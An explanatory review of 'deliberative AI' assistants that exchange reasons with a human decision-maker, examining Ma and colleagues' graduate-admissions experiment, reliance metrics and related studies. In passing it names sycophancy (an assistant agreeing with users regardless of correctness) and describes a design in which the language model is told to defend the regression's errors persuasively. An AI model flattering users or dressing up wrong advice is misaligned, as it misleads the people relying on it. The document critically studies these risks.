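# Deliberative AI for human decision-making: how it is designed and what evaluations show

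## What is deliberative AI, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Deliberative AI is an AI assistant that exchanges reasons with a person before or while they make a decision. The person has the final say. The term is unrelated to "deliberative alignment", a method for training models to reason over written safety rules, and it doesn't cover systems in which models deliberate only with each other.

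Suppose an admissions officer and an AI disagree about an applicant to a graduate programme. The AI recommends admission and estimates that the applicant's grade average (GPA) adds 13 percentage points to the chance of an offer. The officer has read the same file and thinks the GPA lowers the chance by 5 points. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses these two figures to show how a person and a model can weigh the same item differently. The officer and the AI might still agree completely about the recommendation letters.

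The usual interface shows the recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the officer can only accept or reject it as a whole. The officer may believe that the model has misjudged the GPA because engineering is an unusually hard degree (a participant in a pilot study by Ma and colleagues made a similar argument), but cannot tell the model so or ask what the 13 points are based on.

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI advises and a person makes the final decision. The advice is static if the person can read it but not discuss it. A deliberative assistant would let the officer contest the GPA but not the letters, and it might then revise its recommendation.

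### Relying on advice, well and badly

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. Researchers often measure over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that end in a wrong human decision, and under-reliance as the share of correct suggestions that do. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice, case by case. It depends on discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it.

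People can follow AI advice less often without judging it any better. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 applicants. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions and 20 wrong ones. If he becomes suspicious and rejects a quarter of the recommendations at random, he catches 5 mistakes but also rejects 20 good recommendations, which leaves him with 65 correct decisions. His over-reliance, the share of the AI's mistakes he accepts, has fallen from 100% to 75%, although he is no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

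*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking as a detection problem and finds that taking more advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. An assistant that merely makes people agree with it more often can therefore raise their accuracy without teaching them to spot its errors. The field would like complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes that human-AI teams often fail to outperform their strongest member.

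Most experiments in this area borrow their procedure from the psychology of advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version, in which the participant makes an initial prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. Comparing the two answers lets the researcher see what the advice changed. For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A weight of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means they fully adopted the advice. If the officer first puts an applicant's chances at 40%, the AI says 80%, and the officer settles on 50%, the weight is 0.25.

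People usually adjust their estimates toward advice less than they should. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward advisors whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward apparently good ones. When two estimates are independent and well-meant, moving halfway is sensible because the average usually beats a single estimate. People seem to give AI and human advice similar weight. In a forecasting task with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured a weight of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

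One explanation for why people discount advice, described in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If that is the cause, exchanging reasons should help, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every trial and saw the adviser's confidence, yet they still favoured their own judgement and missed an average of 13% of the possible accuracy gains. However, feedback and confidence ratings help a person judge how good an adviser is, but they don't explain why the adviser gave a particular answer.

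### Two earlier remedies

Designers first tried adding explanations, hoping that people who could see why an AI recommended something would notice when the reason was bad. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews a series of experiments in which explanations had little effect on decisions, and a few in which they helped. Explanations commonly fail because people do not engage with them. Miller describes expert board gamers who gave little attention to an AI assistant's recommendations, and typically gave no more to the explanations when researchers added them. Some people also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, which makes over-reliance more likely.

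In some studies, though, explanations have helped. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise when an AI was unreliable. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites another in which people over-relied less when the interface highlighted the parts of an explanation that matched their own rationale. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared several kinds of support and found that explanations from a language model gave the best performance in language-based logical reasoning, while other kinds worked better for other tasks.

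The record for interventions in general looks mixed. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. They counted positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

Cognitive forcing leaves the AI's explanation unchanged but adds a rule to the interface that makes people think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment that later work often returns to. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. They simulated an AI that recognised the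 right ingredient 75% of the time. When it erred, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing a harmless one.

Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. There were three forcing designs. One made people click to see the suggestion, another made them answer first and then update their answer (the judge-advisor procedure again), and the third made them wait 30 seconds.

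| | No AI | Explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement correct, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI, and overall scores barely changed. A quarter of the scored questions came with wrong advice, so the published averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. These are rough estimates, not figures reported by Buçinca and colleagues. If they are about right, forcing improved performance a lot when the advice was wrong and reduced it slightly in the more common case when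 the advice was right, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The gain per question was larger than the loss, so people may have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but averages like these can't establish that.

When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In the wrong-AI cases, the half of the sample higher in this trait got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% with explanations. The other half did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% with explanations, a difference that could be chance. All these results come from one low-stakes task in 2021 that didn't use a language model.

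Reducing over-reliance also solves only part of the problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance to be the more common failure. Ma and colleagues object that forcing can push people toward under-reliance and does nothing about the disagreement itself. Our admissions officer would think harder about the GPA but would still have no way to find out whether the model's prediction was well founded.

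### Where the idea of deliberation comes from

Political theorists took up reason-giving long before interface designers did. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that political decisions should come from discussion in which people justify their positions, listen and are willing to change their minds, and not just from counting the preferences they started with. Much of this goes back to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences, and that people discover such norms by giving and criticising reasons.

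That ideal is demanding, and its vagueness makes it hard to measure. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) turned it into the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme for speeches. Coders pick out each speech that contains a demand (a proposal about what should or should not happen) and score the speech in seven categories.

| Category | What the speaker does |
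|---|---|
| Participation | 0: suffers an interruption; 1: speaks normally |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason; 1: gives a reason but does not link it to the demand; 2: makes one complete inference; 3: makes at least two |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to group interests; 1: stays neutral; 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect toward groups | 0: makes only negative remarks; 1: implies respect; 2: expresses it |
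| Respect toward demands | Same codes as for groups |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: disparages them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate |

Steenbergen and colleagues tested their scoring method on a British House of Commons debate on women's issues. One MP argued for taxing men and women separately because it would give abused women the courage to leave. This argument scores 2 for justification because it contains one complete inference. Two coders agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements, but on only 73% of those about the level of justification. All 56 speeches scored zero on constructive politics because none offered a compromise.

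Ma and colleagues adapted the index into five requirements for an AI: an equal voice for both sides, rational justification, constructive updates of opinion, interactivity, and respect. The requirements leave out the common good, which makes sense for a decision about one applicant.

The DQI, a standard borrowed from politics, measures the quality of talk, and Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left open whether better talk produces better outcomes. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that researchers have not established what score counts as high or low. Admissions predictions can be checked against a right answer, and an argument can get the top score for justification and still be false, so a pleasant and well-reasoned conversation is no evidence that the officer decided well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* warns that fluent but incorrect rationales may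 hide a language model's errors, which makes this problem more pressing.

### The choices that separate one system from another

"Deliberative AI" covers quite different designs. Five choices do most of the separating.

1. Who gives an opinion first? The officer may have to commit before seeing the AI's view, or may read the AI's view and react to it.
2. Does the AI recommend an answer? Miller imagines two friends. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you propose and gives evidence for and against. Miller favours tools like Prudence, and so did all but three of more than 100 people he surveyed at a talk. The meal experiment is a reason not to lean on that vote, since the designs people preferred were not the ones that protected them from errors.
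3. Is there a conversation? An interface can make people think, or lay out evidence on both sides, without accepting a single question. A conversational one lets the officer ask about the 13 points and answer back.
4. Can the AI change its opinion? The assistant of Ma and colleagues can, depending partly on how strong it rates the person's argument. An AI that never moves is hard to deliberate with. One that moves too easily runs into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of whether the user is right.
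5. Does one person decide, or a group? With a group, the AI may support a discussion among people instead of taking a side in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) takes that route and scores the participants' chat messages on an adapted DQI, with a language model as the coder. Its main outcome is how well people deliberated with each other, and whether they reached a correct answer is a separate matter.

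## How does a deliberative assistant work, and what did a controlled test find?

The admissions system of Ma and colleagues is a useful example because they describe each component and tested the system against both static advice and people working alone. They ran the test in August 2023 with GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. They posted a first version of the paper in March 2024 and a revised one in March 2025 for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Some figures below, including the decision times and the weight of advice, come from the first version.

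### Disagreeing about one attribute at a time

Textbooks divide a decision into seven steps, from identifying the problem to evaluating the result. Ma and colleagues put the discussion at the fourth step, weighing the evidence. By then someone has usually defined the question and the options, and a person and an AI tend to disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

To make the disagreement visible, they break a decision into four parts. The decision is whether to admit or reject. A dimension is anything that bears on the decision, such as the GPA. An opinion is how strongly that dimension favors admitting or rejecting, and evidence is the basis for that opinion. The AI's evidence comes from its training data, while the officer can also draw on a rule of thumb or the memory of a student who did badly.

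The paper also calls the opinion the "weight of evidence", meaning a number of percentage points for or against admission. This is simpler than the term's usual meaning in statistics, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

The system takes the officer through four activities, the first of which is eliciting his opinions. He sees the applicant's profile and a slider for each attribute, all starting at zero. His overall prediction adds up the slider values, so dragging the GPA slider to −5 lowers it by five points. The AI's sliders stay hidden until he submits his own.

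In the next step, alignment, the software puts both sets of opinions on one scale. It shows the AI's sliders beside the officer's, lists the agreements and ranks the disagreements. Ma and colleagues counted a gap of 15 points as a conflict, based on a pilot study, so the 18-point gap between the officer's −5 and the AI's +13 would qualify.

In the discussion, the assistant picks the attribute with the largest gap and asks the officer for his reasons. He can give them, or ask where the 13 points come from. After each exchange, he can change his opinion, keep it or continue the discussion. He can also raise any other attribute at any time.

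Both the officer and the AI can change their opinions during the discussion. If the officer moves his GPA slider, his overall prediction moves with it. The AI's opinion can shift part of the way toward his, and it shifts further when his argument scores well and when the model is less certain. This changes the AI's stated opinion on this applicant but not the underlying model, so an identical applicant tomorrow would start with the same 13 points.

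### Where the 13 points come from

The AI's opinions come from a domain model, not from the language model. The domain model is a small linear regression, trained only for this task, that places each applicant on a scale of strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. Ma and colleagues fitted it to 70 of 100 applicant profiles, which list attributes such as GPA, test scores, country, major, the rank of the undergraduate university and the strength of the recommendation letters. When they merged the four labels into "reject" and "accept", the model was right on 80% of the remaining 30 profiles.

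To get from one overall prediction to opinions on single attributes, they used SHAP, a popular method that splits a model's prediction into a contribution from each attribute. In a linear model the calculation is easy, provided one treats the attributes as independent:

contribution of GPA = coefficient of GPA × (this applicant's GPA − average GPA)

The prediction for this applicant is the average prediction plus the contributions. If the average prediction is 50%, the GPA adds 13 points, the letters add 8 and the test scores subtract 6, the prediction for this applicant is 65%. People also tend to add up points for and against, so the sliders let the officer state his view in the same form.

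A raw SHAP value such as 2.15 means little to a layperson, so Ma and colleagues converted the four-label scale to a range of 0 to 100% and scaled the contributions to match. The resulting percentage is a rescaled rating, though it looks like a probability. Nobody has checked whether 65% of the applicants who score 65% get in.

The comparison can also mislead, because the model measures every GPA against the average applicant's, while the officer may use a different baseline. One pilot participant was surprised that the AI counted a GPA of 3.26 against an applicant, since it was not much lower than the previous applicant's 3.5. An 18-point disagreement on a slider can come partly from this difference in baselines.

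SHAP also doesn't show why an attribute matters. To explain this, the system looks up patterns in the training data, such as the percentile of the applicant's GPA. Ma and colleagues concede that these patterns may not exactly match the model's own explanation. The system may therefore give the officer a fact about GPAs that isn't the reason for the 13 points.

The language model only works out what the officer means and phrases the answer, two jobs it does well. Letting it do everything would be much simpler, but if asked how a GPA of 3.6 affects an applicant's chances, it would give a number that might not be based on any actual applicants. Ma and colleagues call it highly irresponsible to hold such discussions on the basis of a language model's opinions alone, because these models can generate credible falsehoods. The regression's figure is at least traceable, since anyone with the data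 can rerun it and get 13.

### One message through the system

The software has three layers. The communication layer is GPT-3.5 with several different prompts. The knowledge layer holds the domain model and its training data. The control layer sits between them, runs the conversation, and fetches the facts the language model needs.

Suppose the officer types that a 3.6 GPA is nothing special because middle-ranking universities give high grades. One participant in the experiment made much the same argument. The assistant processes the message as follows.

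1. The system wraps the message in a prompt for the intention analyser, part of the communication layer. It returns a short structured record: the attributes are GPA and university rank, and the argument is that one affects the meaning of the other.
2. The knowledge extractor, in the control layer, matches this type of argument to a query and runs it on the domain model and the training data. Here it could look up where a 3.6 falls among applicants from middle-ranking universities.
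3. The regulator, also in the control layer, takes the result and writes a new prompt. This contains the finding, the domain model's overall decision and its opinion on the GPA, and instructs the language model to stay consistent with them.
4. The deliberation facilitator, which is GPT-3.5 again, writes the reply. Its prompt asks it to show that it has understood the officer's point and to respond critically.

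Another component, the argument evaluator, has GPT-3.5 grade the officer's message on nine criteria, including clarity, relevance, logic and evidence. It averages the grades into a score from 0 to 1, which helps determine how far the AI's opinion moves.

Ma and colleagues based the queries on a pilot in which 30 people argued with an early version of the assistant. The researchers sorted the resulting 226 statements into six types.

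| What the person does | Share of statements | What the extractor looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Judges how high or low a value is | 15% | Its percentile, and the average, median and range |
| Argues about how much an attribute matters in general | 10% | Its overall importance and its correlation with admission |
| Challenges a contribution without giving evidence | 20% | How the prediction changes if the value is random |
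| Compares the value with another one | 18% | The difference in prediction between the two |
| Argues that attributes affect each other | 10% | Figures for a subgroup, such as graduates of top universities |
| Argues from experience or belief | 34% | Nothing |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some statements fit more than one type.)

The analyser recognised these types with 96% accuracy. Accuracy may be lower for new users, since the team refined the prompts on the pilot data. The argument scores agreed well with scores from two of the researchers (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

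For the largest group of statements, the extractor has no relevant information to retrieve. One participant, for example, gave the statement of purpose extra weight because it is the only place where applicants present themselves in their own words. That is a sensible argument, and it can't be settled with percentiles. In such cases GPT-3.5 composes an answer with only the domain model's predictions to guide it. The division of labour, in which one model supplies the facts and the other handles the conversation, therefore covers roughly two thirds of what people wanted to say. In the later experiment, 15 of the 48 people who used the assistant complained that it relied too heavily on data over logic, and ten complained that it failed to consider their reasoning.

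The regulator also keeps the replies in line with the domain model when that model is wrong. If the regression has misjudged an applicant, GPT-3.5 still has instructions to defend the mistake politely and with statistics. The prompts protect the officer from facts that the language model has made up, but not from errors in the regression.

### The experiment

Ma and colleagues recruited 174 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 153 after attention checks. All of them lived in the United States and had at some point gained admission to an American graduate programme. Each judged four applicants, after a practice case, under one of three conditions:

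- 54 people worked alone.
- 51 people used explainable AI. They made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with the contribution of each attribute, and then gave a final answer.
- 48 people used the deliberative assistant.

The second group received static advice but, like the deliberative group, had to answer first. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, so this group was a tougher comparison than one shown the AI's answer straight away.

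The team deliberately chose four difficult applicants, with borderline profiles on which people and the AI had disagreed in a pilot. The regression was right on 80% of its test set but on only two of these four applicants.

| | Deliberative AI | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Final decision matched the AI's | 57% | 68% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing at first | 23% | 51% |
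| Over-reliance | 47% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 32% | 29% |
| Weight of advice (median) | 0.085 | 0.538 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.47 | 5.52 |
| Time per decision (median) | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in under-reliance. People working alone took a median of 23 seconds per decision, so static advice added only ten seconds, which is barely enough time to read an explanation carefully.

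People with explainable AI rated their confidence in their answers at 6.0 out of 7, against 5.59 for people working alone, although they were no more accurate. Ma and colleagues call this illusory confidence. People who used the deliberative assistant were less satisfied than people working alone, and one of them found it annoying to have to look for evidence that he was right. The three groups did not differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the task, even though one group spent ten times as long on it as another.

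The conversations were short. A typical decision involved two rounds of discussion about two attributes, only one of which the system had marked as a conflict. Participants expressed doubts about the AI's view in 32% of the conversations, acknowledged its arguments in 17%, and reconsidered or corrected their own view in 15%. When asked afterwards, 43 of the 48 participants said the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions.

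### How much the result supports

On average, participants got 2.4 out of four applicants right with the deliberative assistant (59.8%) and 2.1 with explainable AI (52.4%). A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the true difference between 1 and 14 percentage points, so the benefit could be substantial or close to nothing.

People who had no AI scored between the two AI groups, and in the first version of the paper Ma and colleagues report that neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer this assistant to static advice, but it doesn't establish that using it is better than working alone. It also doesn't establish complementary performance, because although the deliberative group beat the AI, which was right only half the time, it did not clearly beat unaided people.

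Participants appeared to be better at telling good advice from bad with the deliberative assistant than with explainable AI. Each decision had only two possible answers, so the reliance ratios show how often people's final answers matched the AI's. With the deliberative assistant, they matched in 68% of the cases where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 21 percentage points. With explainable AI, the figures were 71% and 65%, a gap of 6 points.

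But these ratios count every final answer that matches the AI's, including answers that people reached by themselves and never reconsidered. An officer who ignores the AI and gets 60% of such applicants right, whether or not the AI does, would match it in 60% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. This 20-point gap is almost the same as the deliberative group's, even though the officer never evaluated the AI's advice.

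The real participants behaved much like this officer. Their median weight of advice was 0.085, so the typical opinion moved less than a tenth of the way toward the AI's. At least a quarter of opinions did not move toward it at all. One plausible reading is that static advice pulled people toward an AI no better than a coin flip, while the deliberative assistant left them roughly where they started. That would be a benefit when the AI is this poor, but a drawback when it is good. Testing whether people also became more discerning would require splitting the switches by whether the AI was right, to see if people yielded mainly to correct advice.

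Ma and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the assistant does more than make people work harder, because over-reliance fell and under-reliance did not rise significantly. The samples are too small for this to be strong evidence. By the same kind of rough calculation, under-reliance could have changed by anything from an 8-point fall to a 14-point rise, and a 14-point rise would cancel most of the benefit seen when the advice was wrong.

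Even if the whole gain is real, the experiment doesn't show that the discussion caused it. People with the deliberative assistant put a number on every attribute before they saw the AI's view, whereas people with explainable AI gave only an overall prediction. Someone who has just built up a total from separate judgements may be reluctant to abandon it, whatever the AI replies. The chat also supplied percentiles and other statistics that the explainable AI did not show, and the deliberative group spent seven times as long on each decision. An extra group with the sliders but no chat would have made these effects much easier to separate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for an ablation study, which removes one component at a time.

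The regression favoured American applicants. It added 11 points for being from the United States and subtracted 4 for being from Asia, and two of the four applicants were Asian. In the deliberative group, 15 of the 48 participants noticed a bias and challenged it, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. Users of the explainable AI also saw each attribute's contribution and may have noticed the bias just as often, but they had no chat box in which to object, so the result doesn't show that discussion exposes bias. Ma and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data, and the correct answers come from the same synthetic dataset. A participant who refused to mark an applicant down for being Asian could therefore have had good reasons and still lost accuracy.

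That dataset simulates applicants to one American public university from published aggregate statistics. It includes ratings of essays and letters but not the texts themselves, so participants could argue about how much a strong letter should count but not about its contents. The participants were not admissions staff, and they had little at stake beyond their pay and a 50-cent bonus for getting more than 75% right, which required judging all four applicants correctly.

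The test also used only four applicants. It measured over-reliance on just the two that the AI got wrong, and a different pair might have been easier or harder to argue about. In a pilot with eight or ten applicants, still far fewer than a real officer reviews, sessions ran past an hour, and many people stopped discussing after three or four applicants and just dragged the sliders.

### Later systems

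*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025), which argues for language models that help people argue well, cites the admissions study as evidence that principles of deliberation improve accuracy in sensitive decisions. The study found an improvement only over static advice, so this summary is generous. The paper also cites research in which language models struggled to recognise valid counterarguments. This matters for the system above, which uses GPT-3.5 to grade the user's arguments.

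*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) objects to the basic set-up, in which the person and the AI each state a position and then argue about the differences. It proposes instead an AI that extends the person's own reasoning. Our officer would presumably get help working out what follows from his doubts about the GPA, rather than having to defend them against a rival figure of 13 points. The paper also says that most earlier studies used simple or generic tasks.

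Other projects share parts of this architecture, but those described here address different problems and do not repeat the admissions experiment. The closest in structure is *BoardroomAI* (2026), in which a person steers a discussion among several AI agents. A moderator turns each of the person's messages into a formal operation, such as adding or challenging a claim, much as the intention analyser sorts messages into types, but it asks for confirmation if the meaning is ambiguous. A separate retriever supplies evidence and has no vote. The system also tracks whether each objection is open, answered, accepted, rejected with a stated basis or deferred by the person. If required questions remain open, it abstains or returns the decision as unresolved. The admissions assistant has no such rule, so its user can move on to the next applicant without resolving any disagreements.

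*OmouAI* (2026) is a system for discussing public policy with simulated stakeholders and experts. It combines language models with computational argumentation, which represents a debate as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Users can inspect and contest the scored arguments. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, participants knew that the AI could change its opinion but not how. The change depended partly on the grade GPT-3.5 gave their arguments.

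Some later evaluations also lack an ablation. *EJAI* (2026) is an assistant that helps residents prepare for town hall meetings about data centres. It points out missing data, simulates stakeholders and lays out the considerations in a "deliberation matrix". Its developers tested it with 15 people, who each used three versions in varying order. Because the full version combined several features, the developers claim only that the versions differed, not that any single feature caused the effect.

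## How can an evaluation tell better judgement from a shift in reliance?

Two people can reach the same accuracy in different ways, one by following the AI almost every time and the other by following it mainly when it is right. To tell them apart, researchers need to know each person's answer before seeing the advice, the AI's recommendation and the correct answer.

Suppose the admissions officer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and commits to an answer each time before seeing the AI's. He is right 60% of the time on his own, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

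| AI | Officer's first answer | Cases | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 | – | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | – | 0 |

He ends up with 73 correct decisions. Researchers could describe the same 100 decisions with any of these measures:

| Measure | Formula | Officer |
|---|---|---|
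| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 75/100 = 75% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 19/44 = 43% |
| Over-reliance (O) | Wrong final answers after wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 11/20 = 55% |
| Under-reliance (U) | Wrong final answers after correct advice ÷ all correct advice | 16/80 = 20% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right | 16/32 = 50% |
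| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong | 9/12 = 75% |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | Correct final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 25/44 = 57% |

### What each measure misses

The agreement fraction does not depend on whether the AI was right. It also includes the 56 cases in which the officer's initial answer already matched the AI's, so agreeing required no change. The switch fraction leaves those cases out, but it would still be 43% if most of his switches had been mistakes.

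Over-reliance and under-reliance take correctness into account, but not the person's first answer. The officer's over-reliance of 55% covers 11 of 20 cases. The AI misled him in three of those 11, and in the other eight his first answer was already wrong.

RAIR and RSR avoid this problem because they are calculated only from disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues proposed them in 2023, according to Raees and Papangelis. If a person switches at random, the two add up to about 100%, however often he switches. The officer's add up to 125%, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. Each is easy to misread without the other, since someone who always switches has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero.

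RAIR and RSR leave out the eight cases in which the officer and the AI made the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. This matters for a deliberative assistant, because a good discussion might make the officer doubt an answer that both sides had got wrong, and neither measure would capture that. Both measures also need a lot of data. The officer's RSR is calculated from only 12 of 100 cases, and someone who judges only four applicants may not produce any cases of that kind.

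Accuracy under initial disagreement combines both kinds of disagreement in one figure, so it depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. If the officer had switched to the AI's answer every time without thinking, he would have scored 73% instead of 57%.

The same name can refer to different measures. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that counts only the cases where a person gave up a correct first answer, then divides that count by all initial disagreements. It gives the officer 3/44, or 7%, while the formula in the table gives 55%. Of the 22 studies in their review, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. A study that reports only over-reliance can't show whether people became more discerning.

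### How reliance and discrimination add up to accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. After correct advice, the person ends up right unless he under-relies, which contributes *a*(1 − U) to his accuracy. After wrong advice, he ends up right unless he over-relies, which contributes (1 − *a*)(1 − O). Together:

accuracy = *a*(1 − U) + (1 − *a*)(1 − O)

For the officer this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.73, as in the first table.

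With only two possible answers, 1 − U is how often his final answer matches correct advice, and O is how often it matches wrong advice. Call the average of these two rates F (how much he follows the AI overall) and the gap between them D. A little algebra turns the formula into:

accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)F + D/2

A wider gap (D) always raises the officer's accuracy, by an amount that doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy (*a*). The effect of F does depend on *a*. If the officer follows the AI 10 points less often whether it is right or wrong, so that D is unchanged, his accuracy rises by 4 points when the AI is right 30% of the time, stays the same when it is right half the time, and falls by 6 points when it is right 80% of the time.

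People who rely less on an AI, however, usually fall back on their own judgement rather than reject its advice at random. This changes F and D together, and it helps only if they are more accurate than the AI. Even an officer who ignores the AI will agree with it more often when it is right, as long as his own judgement is better than chance. Checking D is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and researchers still need the first answers to find out where the gap came from.

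The ratios from the admissions experiment show how much depends on *a*. O was 0.47 with the deliberative assistant and 0.65 with explainable AI, while U was 0.32 and 0.29 respectively.

| Accuracy of the AI | Deliberative AI | Explainable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (as in the experiment) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The first row is close to the accuracies that Ma and colleagues reported, 59.8% and 52.4%. The other rows are illustrative, since people might well treat a better AI differently, which would change the ratios. On these figures, an advantage of more than 7 points over static advice nearly disappears when the AI is 80% accurate, as it was on its full test set, and static advice does better above about 86%. At 80%, both groups would also do much worse than someone who accepted every recommendation.

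The crossover is very uncertain because it depends on a 3-point difference in under-reliance that was not statistically significant. If deliberation raised under-reliance by 14 points, which is consistent with the data, static advice would do better once the AI was right 56% of the time. If deliberation didn't raise under-reliance at all, it would never do worse than static advice.

### An accuracy gain without better judgement

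In an experiment on used-car prices, people shifted the opposite way and followed the AI more. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices in car advertisements were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of them according to three automotive experts.

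The model assessed each car three times: from the photos, from the specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment. Some also saw the two partial assessments, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

Accuracy (which Mishra and colleagues also call appropriate reliance) rose from 61.8% with the combined verdict alone to 66.9% with everything on display. Participants who saw everything followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% instead of 56.2%). In the formula, F rose by 9 points and D by only about 1. The rise in F accounts for 4.5 points of the 5.1-point improvement in accuracy.

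Mishra and colleagues conclude that the extra information made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to detect. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but each person saw only four wrong recommendations, so the estimate of D is imprecise. A rough calculation that treats all decisions as independent gives a range from a 9-point fall in D to an 11-point rise.

When the two partial verdicts on a car agreed, showing them made participants follow correct advice more often (80% of the time, up from 71%) and reject wrong advice less often (25%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement gave no indication of whether the advice was correct. Participants seem to have read it as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the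 same model.

The car experiment is relevant to the admissions assistant, which also breaks a recommendation into parts. Showing people the parts is evidently not enough to make them more discerning.

### A case where people did judge better

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a more encouraging result. In one of its three studies, 80 university students in four groups of 20 answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong. They measured how often students agreed with correct advice and how often they found the right answer themselves when the advice was wrong.

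| What the students saw | Agreed with correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

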